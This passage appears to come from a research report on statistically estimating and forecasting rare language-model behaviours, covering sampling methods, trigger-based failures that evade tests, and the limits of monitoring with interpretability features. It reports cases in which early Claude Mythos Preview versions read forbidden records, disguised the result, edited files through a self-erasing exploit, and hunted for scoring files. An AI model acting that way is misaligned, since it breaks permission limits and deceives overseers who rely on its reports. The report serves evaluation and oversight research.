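Extrapolation could be especially risky for a feature that tracks a distinct concept. Suppose a feature's strength before thresholding follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary snippets, but is about 10 on the one snippet in 100,000 that contains the concept. With a threshold of 5, the true firing rate is about 1 in 100,000. A bell curve fitted to all the text would give a rate of about 3 in 10 million, roughly 35 times too low. A sample of 65,000 snippets would have a slightly better than even chance of containing no example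 of the concept, in which case there would be no evidence in the data that the curve was wrong.

### How to score an estimate

Comparing these methods requires a loss function, which says how bad each error is. Squared error won't do, because estimating one in a billion as zero would hardly count as an error at all. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability ÷ estimate

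An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 94 and 3.6. Penalising underestimates more heavily makes sense for safety, but an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever none of its samples triggers the response.

To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, ax^c + b, fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. After this adjustment, both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD. GLD was barely better than the best constant estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But an auditor wouldn't have the true probabilities needed for the adjustment, so the comparison probably makes importance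 sampling look more useful than it would be in an audit.

Despite this ranking, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is more interested in methods that don't search for triggers. Its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if one treats the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains some unguessable sign that it is in real use would pose a similar problem, because every search for that sign would fail and importance sampling would return zero.

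### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same distributions and range of probabilities to test another method, multilevel splitting. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

P = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × …

Their version works on a model's activations instead of its input text:

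1. Collect 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs, whiten them, and choose a probability distribution, called the activation prior, to describe them.
2. Take 2,000 activations and score each by the target token's lead over its strongest rival. The lead is negative unless the model would output the target.
3. Set a level that 40% of the activations reach, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
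5. Move each one through 900 small random steps that keep it typical of the activation prior, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
6. Repeat from the scoring step until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived.

At 40% per level, it takes about 13 levels to reach a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 23 to reach 1 in a billion. An auditor could use the same procedure for a feature by scoring activations by the feature's strength before thresholding.

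Parulekar and Liu also wanted a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Theirs is

loss = ∫ |t − P| ÷ (t + ε)^α dt

taken over all values of t between the estimate and the true probability P. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. The exponent α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At 1.5 it treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate about equally, and at 2 it is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε. They then rescaled the results so that the same relative error counts about equally at any probability. The table shows the average losses, where lower is better.

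| Method | Equal penalties: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Underestimates penalised more: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

ITGIS and MHIS came last in Parulekar and Liu's study, because they often found no triggers for the rarest tokens and estimated zero. This reverses the order in Wu and Hilton's study, probably because Parulekar and Liu didn't use known probabilities to adjust the estimates. They also fixed an error in the published code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

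Multilevel splitting did best, or roughly tied for best, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. QLD did much better when underestimates were penalized more. QLD usually overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens, while multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. A few bad failures make up most of multilevel splitting's loss. For example, hexadecimal strings account for more than 90% of its loss on the two-layer model when underestimates are penalized more.

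An auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour has good reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate the behaviour's probability. QLD tended to overestimate in these tests, but its next estimate could still be below the true probability. Parulekar and Liu likewise say that their own method can't certify that a model is safe.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48% of its value. Some of the rarest tokens probably passed the one-in-a-billion cut-off by chance. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the least certain targets, multilevel splitting no longer consistently beat QLD with equal penalties. Multilevel splitting still did better on the rarer remaining tokens, but QLD did better on the most common ones in the two larger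 models.

### When the activation prior is wrong

Multilevel splitting estimates how often the target would appear if activations followed the fitted prior. More compute makes that estimate more precise but can't correct the prior. Parulekar and Liu assumed that each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often.

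They tested how much the choice of prior matters using 12 target tokens for hexadecimal strings on the two-layer model. With a bell curve as the prior, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With their standard prior, only one was, and with a prior that makes extreme values even more frequent, none were. The choice of prior made little difference for two other input distributions. Twelve tokens is a very small sample, but the drop from 11 to none is too large to be chance.

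Running the method again wouldn't reveal this error. In a separate test with five runs per token, repeated estimates typically differed by no more than about 25%, while errors across tokens typically ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. An auditor who repeated the estimate five times and reported the spread could be very confident in a figure that was a thousand times too low. Comparing several priors and testing the method on features common enough to check by scanning would be safer, although good results on those features wouldn't guarantee good results on rarer ones.

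The moved activations may not correspond to any text. Even if the method finds a combination of activations that would make a feature fire, the auditor has no passage to read and so can't tell whether the firing would be correct.

Computing time is another limit for an auditor with many features. On the two-layer model, each estimate took about 400 seconds with multilevel splitting, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. At 400 seconds each, estimates for a million features would take one machine nearly 13 years. Multilevel splitting is therefore more practical for a few specific features than for a search through a whole SAE.

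### Black-box tests of long and repetitive answers

Splitting can also work without access to activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten open and two commercial models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only prompts and responses. They estimated how often a model would write at least 20,000 tokens, and how often the open models would produce extremely repetitive text.

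Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using a second model's numerical representations of its vocabulary. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts, which makes splitting possible. RareTrap tries 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest or most repetitive responses, and generates 900 more by varying the numbers behind those 100. It repeats this until enough responses pass the threshold. If at least 20 of the first 200 responses already pass, it stops and reports that share.

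When the small model Qwen3-0.6B generated the prompts, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it was about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would find only about one such answer on average. If the prompts at each level were independent, the splitting estimate would have a standard error of about 17% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match it. The true error is probably larger, because each new prompt is a variation on an earlier one.

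In four settings where Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons, which doesn't include anything as rare as the worked feature. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behaviour was so common that splitting wasn't needed. The method also doesn't yet handle ties properly, such as several responses of exactly the same length.

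The commercial models don't quite fit the problem in this section because the tests used their default settings, under which the same prompt can give different answers. A prompt might survive a level because of one unusually long answer that it would rarely produce again. The estimates for these models therefore combine the chance of drawing a certain prompt with the chance of getting a certain answer to it. Estimating how often a fixed prompt produces a rare response is a separate problem.

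The results also depended heavily on how the prompts were generated. Nemotron Nano 9B's answers reached 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time when the prompts came from its own vocabulary representations, compared with 0.93% when they came from Qwen3-0.6B. Neither figure is the model's rate in ordinary use, and Eshra and colleagues say their estimates are for comparing models on the same prompts. A feature's firing rate also depends on the text, so an auditor could estimate it very accurately for random strings of tokens and still not know how often the feature would fire in real conversations.

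### Estimating without running the model

ARC has since tried to estimate rare events from a network's weights alone. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without the attention mechanism of a language model, with inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Their method uses each layer's weights to calculate the mean of each activation, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It passes these summaries from layer to layer without running any example through the network.

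For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is one million, that means an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million, which sampling would have only a 1% chance of producing even once.

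So far this method works only for networks with random weights. Training can create specific, complicated relationships between activations that the method leaves out, and a feature for a rare concept may well depend on them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record this structure as it develops during training and give it to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this. Working with real text is also unsolved, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of what people type into a chatbot.

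## Estimating rare responses and forecasting them at scale

In most of the tests in the previous section, the input fully determined the response. A chatbot's response usually also depends on chance, so a harmful answer can be rare even for a single prompt. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt might therefore produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once, and an auditor who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal.

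The studies below estimate how often a model shows a behaviour, which an auditor needs to know to rule that behaviour out. The same methods could in principle estimate how often a feature fires on a model's own answers, because the text of an answer determines whether the feature fires.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without using jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They took each model's greedy answer, which always uses the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 random answers to each request and had another language model judge whether each was harmful.

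| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more than about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests. A request that never produced a harmful answer isn't necessarily safe either, because by the rule of three, a model could still answer it harmfully up to 3 times in 10,000.

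These percentages depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. An error rate of 1 in 50,000 could explain all of Olmo's 17.9%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. An auditor can check for these mistakes with fairly little work by having a person read one flagged answer for each request, at most 313 answers per model.

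### Sampling from an altered model

Sampling 10,000 answers to each request takes more than 3 million answers per model. To reduce this number, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They sampled from a copy of the model altered to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

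The altered model has to stay close to the original because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Making every token in a 200-token answer 5% more likely makes the whole answer about 17,000 times more likely. Small differences between answers can therefore produce very unequal weights. Angell and colleagues tried alterations of different strengths and used a small share of the requests to choose one that gave stable estimates.

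With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which the researchers tested with 20 leading but harmless questions each.

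The comparison can't confirm much lower rates, since a one-in-10,000 behaviour would appear only once on average in 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and if it does, its measured rate is at least ten times too high. Both methods used the same judge, so their agreement doesn't test the judge's accuracy.

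An auditor could reuse these samples to measure a feature's sensitivity. The altered model supplies many harmful answers, and the weights show how common each would be in the original model's output. The estimate is

sensitivity ≈ total weight of harmful answers on which the feature fires ÷ total weight of all harmful answers

The auditor would have to run each answer through the original model to see whether the feature fires, because the alteration changes the activations. The method could avoid some of the bias in written examples, since answers the original model would plausibly give get more weight. The estimate would be poor, though, if a few answers carried most of the weight. Angell and colleagues didn't try this method.

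### Small changes in wording

The rate for one prompt may be a poor predictor of the rate for another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording.

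Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the difference, because the highest estimate is more likely to be too high. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produced harmful answers sooner, so an auditor has to sample prompts as well as answers.

Angell and colleagues next tested whether rates for some prompts could predict the highest rate among others. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a rate of t or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

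1 − F(t)ⁿ

They estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, and its predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the random split put rewordings of nearly every original request in both groups. A deployment may have a million times as many prompts as the test, including requests unlike any of those tested.

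### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, criticise Angell's approach for needing examples of the behaviour to build and tune the altered model. If the behaviour is rare enough, finding those examples is as hard as the original problem. The criticism matters less for harmful requests, where examples are plentiful, than for a behaviour like sabotage that nobody has seen a model attempt.

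Their method instead trains the altered model with a search signal, a score that can rise before the event has occurred. Training raises this score while penalising the model for moving too far from the original, and the penalty increases when the weights become too unequal. The researchers then sample from the altered model and reweight the answers as before.

Most of the tests asked how often a particular token would appear in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The search signal was the token's own probability at each position. This is an artificial question, but it allowed Yang and colleagues to calculate accurate reference values without waiting for the event. For each ordinary sample, they added up

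p(token at position 1) + p(token at position 2) + …

where each probability depends on the text so far, and the sum stops once the token has appeared. The average over many samples is exactly the chance that the token appears at least once. If its chance is 2 in 100 billion at each of 50 positions, the sum is one in a billion, although the token itself almost certainly never appears.

On the small model GPT-2, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, even counting training. In 50-token texts, it needed about 1,100 samples after training to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. With 128 samples, 95% of its estimates for the rarest tokens, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, were typically within a factor of about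 15.

The gains were smaller on Gemma-2, which has about 20 times as many parameters, and for events involving several tokens. The method needed fewer samples than ordinary sampling in all ten tests that required three tokens to appear, but it used less compute in only four once training was included. The best overall gain was 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order, and real misbehaviour can usually happen in far more ways than these tests allowed.

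Finding a search signal for deception would also be much harder. Yang and colleagues argue that the signal may be too broad but must not be too narrow. For example, if an agent can delete important data only by issuing a delete command, a signal for delete commands will also produce some harmless deletions, which the judge can discard. A signal that covers only one kind of deletion may leave the others so rare in the altered model that the estimate misses them.

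An SAE feature could serve as the signal because its strength changes continuously with the model's activations. But a feature that responded only to marital infidelity in film dialogue would steer the altered model towards such dialogue, and the samples would leave out other forms of deception.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare texts without training an altered model. Their method repeatedly has the original model rewrite a text from some point onward, then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours the rare property. They used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would write text that was very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could with the same number. Many of the hardest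 texts were a single syllable repeated dozens of times.

The method needs a score that changes gradually as a text gets closer to the event. Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference values for the rarest texts. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own token events and found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

These methods estimate rates for prompts the auditor already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what will happen with many more prompts of the same kind. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one random answer to it shows the behaviour. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

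1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt elicits a rare response can be high even if no single prompt is likely to elicit it. With a million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, it is 63%. In other cases, most of the risk comes from a few prompts that are much more likely than the rest to elicit the response, so the forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts.

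The argument uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, and first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

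ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The forecasting method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculates Q(n) for a larger n, and converts it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose, for simplicity, that an auditor fits the line to only two points. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of the second probability is two thirds that of the first. Under the Gumbel assumption, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm by two thirds again.

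| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test that took one answer per prompt would almost certainly have found nothing, yet the forecast gives a clear warning.

### How accurate the forecasts were

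Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared these forecasts with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and forecasting too low is usually the worse error for safety.

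The Gumbel method had a bigger advantage in predicting the share of prompts that would pass a dangerous threshold when none, or almost none, had passed it in the test. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 to 4 for the bell curve.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence of instructions, or of a key word within it. That takes a single pass of the model, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled answers to 10,000 requests and checked them for key words. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer. Estimates like Angell's could replace measuring the probability of a single sentence, and would take less computation than ordinary sampling.

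Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of developer instructions. The Gumbel method's forecasts of the worst case's probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasts matter most when no set of instructions in the test has made the model prefer the bad answer, and in those cases the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the bell curve's 18.

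The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test, because checking forecasts for billions of prompts would cost too much. The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption is risky, because small changes in phrasing in Angell's rewordings moved some elicitation probabilities from one in a million to nearly one in five. Users who deliberately adapt their prompts to the model would cause a larger shift.

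A judge that wrongly marks harmless answers as harmful overstates the risk in the test, but it can make the model look safer at scale. Suppose the auditor in the worked example samples answers, and the judge marks 1 in 10,000 harmless ones as harmful. The two measured probabilities become about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000. Both are too high, but they are now so close together that the forecast for a million prompts falls from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 860.

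### When the visible tail predicts the worst case

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method depends on two assumptions. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score must fall linearly as that score rises, and the test must contain enough high-scoring prompts to show this trend.

Even when both hold, the forecast tends to be too high. If an auditor fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the forecast is, on average, the worst case expected from about 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment has. For a deployment 1,000 times larger than the test, the factor is about 10. This bias comes from fitting a line to a few random extremes, so it appears whatever model the auditor tests. It probably helps explain why only 34% of Jones's forecasts were too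 low.

Other errors depend on the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for both problems in hundreds of thousands of real chatbot conversations, using measures such as reply length and a toxicity score. When they extrapolated from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, the forecasts for toxicity were much too high, apparently because the score has a maximum and the worst conversations were already close to it. The forecasts were too low for one measure of how improbable the text was under a small model. An auditor therefore can't assume a method that worked for one behaviour will work for another.

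The auditor can test the straight-line assumption by using part of the test set to forecast the rest. With 10,000 prompts, for example, forecasts from random groups of 1,000 should roughly match the worst case among the other 9,000. But this check covers only a ninefold increase and can't detect a change in the tail that appears only in samples of more than 10,000 prompts.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

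Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate between two models instead of across prompts. The models are the open model Qwen 3 4B and a less safe version altered to refuse less often. To choose each token, they blend the two models' scores, with a share α from the original and the rest from the altered version. The answers come entirely from the altered version at α = 0 and entirely from the original at α = 1.

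In their experiments, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in roughly a straight line as α rose, once the rate was below 50%. They measured the rate at values of α where harmful answers were still common and extended the line to α = 1. For instance, if the rate were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, the forecast for the original model would be one in a million.

The example also shows that a single answer can change such a forecast a lot. With 100 answers at each value, a 1% rate means one harmful answer. If chance had produced two, the forecast would have been about 1 in 31,000, more than 30 times higher. Pernice and Aranguri measure the rate in steps of 0.05, which gives more points and a steadier line, but the forecast is always a guess where harmful answers are too rare to measure.

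They tested whether the method could tell which harmful requests would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, using requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. It did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. But the comparison used AUC, which measures only how well the requests are ranked and would have been the same if every forecast had been 100 times too low. A good ranking is enough for choosing which requests to investigate, but ruling out a behaviour requires an accurate rate.

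Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested drew answers directly from the less safe model, without the tuning Angell and colleagues used to keep the altered model close to the original. A well-tuned version might do better.

Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in their experiments and acknowledge that it may not hold elsewhere. It seems most likely to hold when the two models would misbehave for the same reason. An auditor who studies a version that refuses less often may learn a lot about how the original handles harmful requests, but little about whether the original would sabotage a task without being asked to.

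### A trigger that leaves no trace

All these methods can fail if the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000 and makes the model give a harmful answer 90% of the time. The auditor tests 1,000 prompts, and the deployed model will receive a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum give the probability that a kind of prompt is missing from the test but present in the deployment:

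(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

where ε is the share of prompts of that kind, m is the size of the test and N is the size of the deployment. Here it is 99%.

Suppose the test prompts look very safe, with only one in 100 having an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a trillion and one in 1,000 having at least 1 in 10 billion. The Gumbel method then forecasts that the worst of a million prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 600,000. Summed over all million prompts, the forecast chance of even one harmful answer is less than 1 in 100,000. In fact, about ten prompts will contain the trigger and the model will give about nine harmful answers, with a 99.99% chance of at least one.

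The forecast is wrong even though the auditor measured every prompt correctly and the points lie on the line. A model without the trigger would have produced the same measurements. Fitting more than ten points or using a more flexible curve wouldn't help, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, because the test contains no information about triggered prompts.

Better estimates for each prompt wouldn't help either. Angell's and Yang's methods could correctly estimate that the model almost never answers the test prompts harmfully. Blending in a less safe model would reveal the problem only if that model misbehaved without the trigger. Even then, it wouldn't show how often the trigger appears in use.

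A larger test of about 300,000 prompts would have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If it did, a few answers to that prompt would almost certainly show the behaviour, so the auditor would not need a forecast to know that the behaviour exists.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts were unusually good at extracting it. The training reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold for passwords the model hadn't seen. With a larger model, the reduction was only about 1.4-fold in three runs. But the training data included the same kind of rare, effective prompts as the final test, so developers couldn't use this method to prepare for a trigger they didn't know about.

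The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimating low probabilities will help prevent worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, which signs of real use could trigger. If the test prompts never contained those signs, ε would be zero on them however many the auditor added, and only conversations from real use could show the behaviour.

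## What monitoring of real models shows

Developers have begun to run SAE features over transcripts of their own models before release. The most detailed public account is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the features to look for episodes worth reading and found some, but it didn't use them to estimate how often any behaviour occurs. The design of this monitoring couldn't have given a useful estimate for a rare behaviour. The card's rates for cover-ups and similar behaviour come from other kinds of monitoring.

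### How Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. An automated pipeline assembled contrasting pairs of examples, which the researchers used to find matching features. They later added features that stood out in individual transcripts.

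The team periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The team discarded clusters where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as fiction, and read the most concerning of the rest.

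The card gives three examples of what this found. A feature for strategic manipulation fired as the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. Features for stealthy investigation and security bypass fired when the model couldn't complete a web browser task with the tools it had and opened the application finder to run shell commands instead. In the third example, the model had to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug in the training scenario. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing fired as it considered emptying the files instead, which it then did.

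Emptying the files was a valid solution, and someone reading only the text might well have overlooked it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as moral could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. The company says it sometimes fixed training problems that monitoring uncovered, but never trained the model directly on feature activations.

This was the first time Anthropic had applied the method at this scale. For its earlier Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had also examined the model's internals, including by suppressing representations of being tested and measuring how behaviour changed. The Mythos Preview card doesn't report how many transcripts the feature pipeline sampled, how many it flagged, or how many of those showed a real problem, so outsiders can't calculate the precision of the flags. Calculating their sensitivity would also require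 labels on transcripts that the pipeline didn't flag.

### What a flag on the top 1% can find

The flagging rule limits precision however good the feature is. If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them, or 1,000 in every 100,000. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 100,000, at most one of those 1,000 flagged transcripts contains it. The behaviour can therefore be at most 100 times as common among flagged transcripts as in the whole sample. A higher threshold can give better precision. The table shows the best possible results for a million transcripts, ten of which contain the behaviour.

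| Threshold | Transcripts flagged | Real cases among the flags, at best | Calibration transcripts needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99th percentile | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.9th | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 99.99th | 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 million |
| 99.999th | 10 | All | 10 million |

The last column gives the number of independent calibration transcripts needed for 100 to score above the threshold, which is enough to estimate the share flagged to within about 10%. A higher threshold would also miss real cases where the feature fires weakly.

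The transcripts with the strongest activations may not contain the worst behaviour. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to continue. If strong natural activations have a similar effect, the model will have refused to continue in some of the top 1% of transcripts.

With 50 features that fired independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be in the top 1% for at least one of them. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because they give a feature more chances to reach a high value. If a feature has a 1% chance of passing the threshold by mistake in 10,000 tokens, it has nearly a 10% chance in 100,000. An auditor can correct for this by calibrating separately for transcripts of different lengths.

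A percentile threshold can miss most cases of even a common behaviour. If 5% of the calibration transcripts contained the behaviour and it produced the highest activations, a threshold set at the top 1% would flag only a fifth of similar cases in new transcripts. The auditor can avoid this by using a calibration set known not to contain the behaviour.

Clustering makes the reading manageable, but a reviewer who reads only a sample from each cluster is much more likely to miss a behaviour that occurs once than one that recurs. Suppose Claude sorts 1,000 flagged transcripts into 20 clusters of 50, and a reviewer reads five at random from each. If only one transcript showed the behaviour, the reviewer would miss it 90% of the time. If 20 of the 50 transcripts in a cluster showed it, the reviewer would see at least one of them 93% of the time.

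Two-phase sampling would provide the missing labels on unflagged transcripts, but reviewers would have to read many of them. If they read 3,000 at random and found no instances of the behaviour, it could still occur in up to one in 1,000 of the rest, which is 100 times the rate in this example.

### How often the model covered its tracks

Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records but accidentally retrieved the answer to its task from them. It submitted that answer without disclosing the source, and widened the confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. In another case, it used an exploit to edit files it had no permission to edit, and designed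 the exploit to disable itself after running.

The card doesn't give the number of interactions or events behind the 0.001%. It separately reports that automated offline monitoring detected clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code. The two figures may be consistent, since they use different units and the second counts only clear cases.

If the rate were exactly 0.001%, an auditor would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one cover-up. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% takes more data once some cover-ups have occurred. Anthropic describes three. If those were the only ones in n interactions, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 7.75/n, which falls to 0.001% at about 775,000 interactions.

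Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version of the model. This is more reassuring the more people had used that version. If the earlier rate was one in a million transcripts, a million transcripts from the final version would have a 37% chance of containing no cover-ups even if the rate had not changed.

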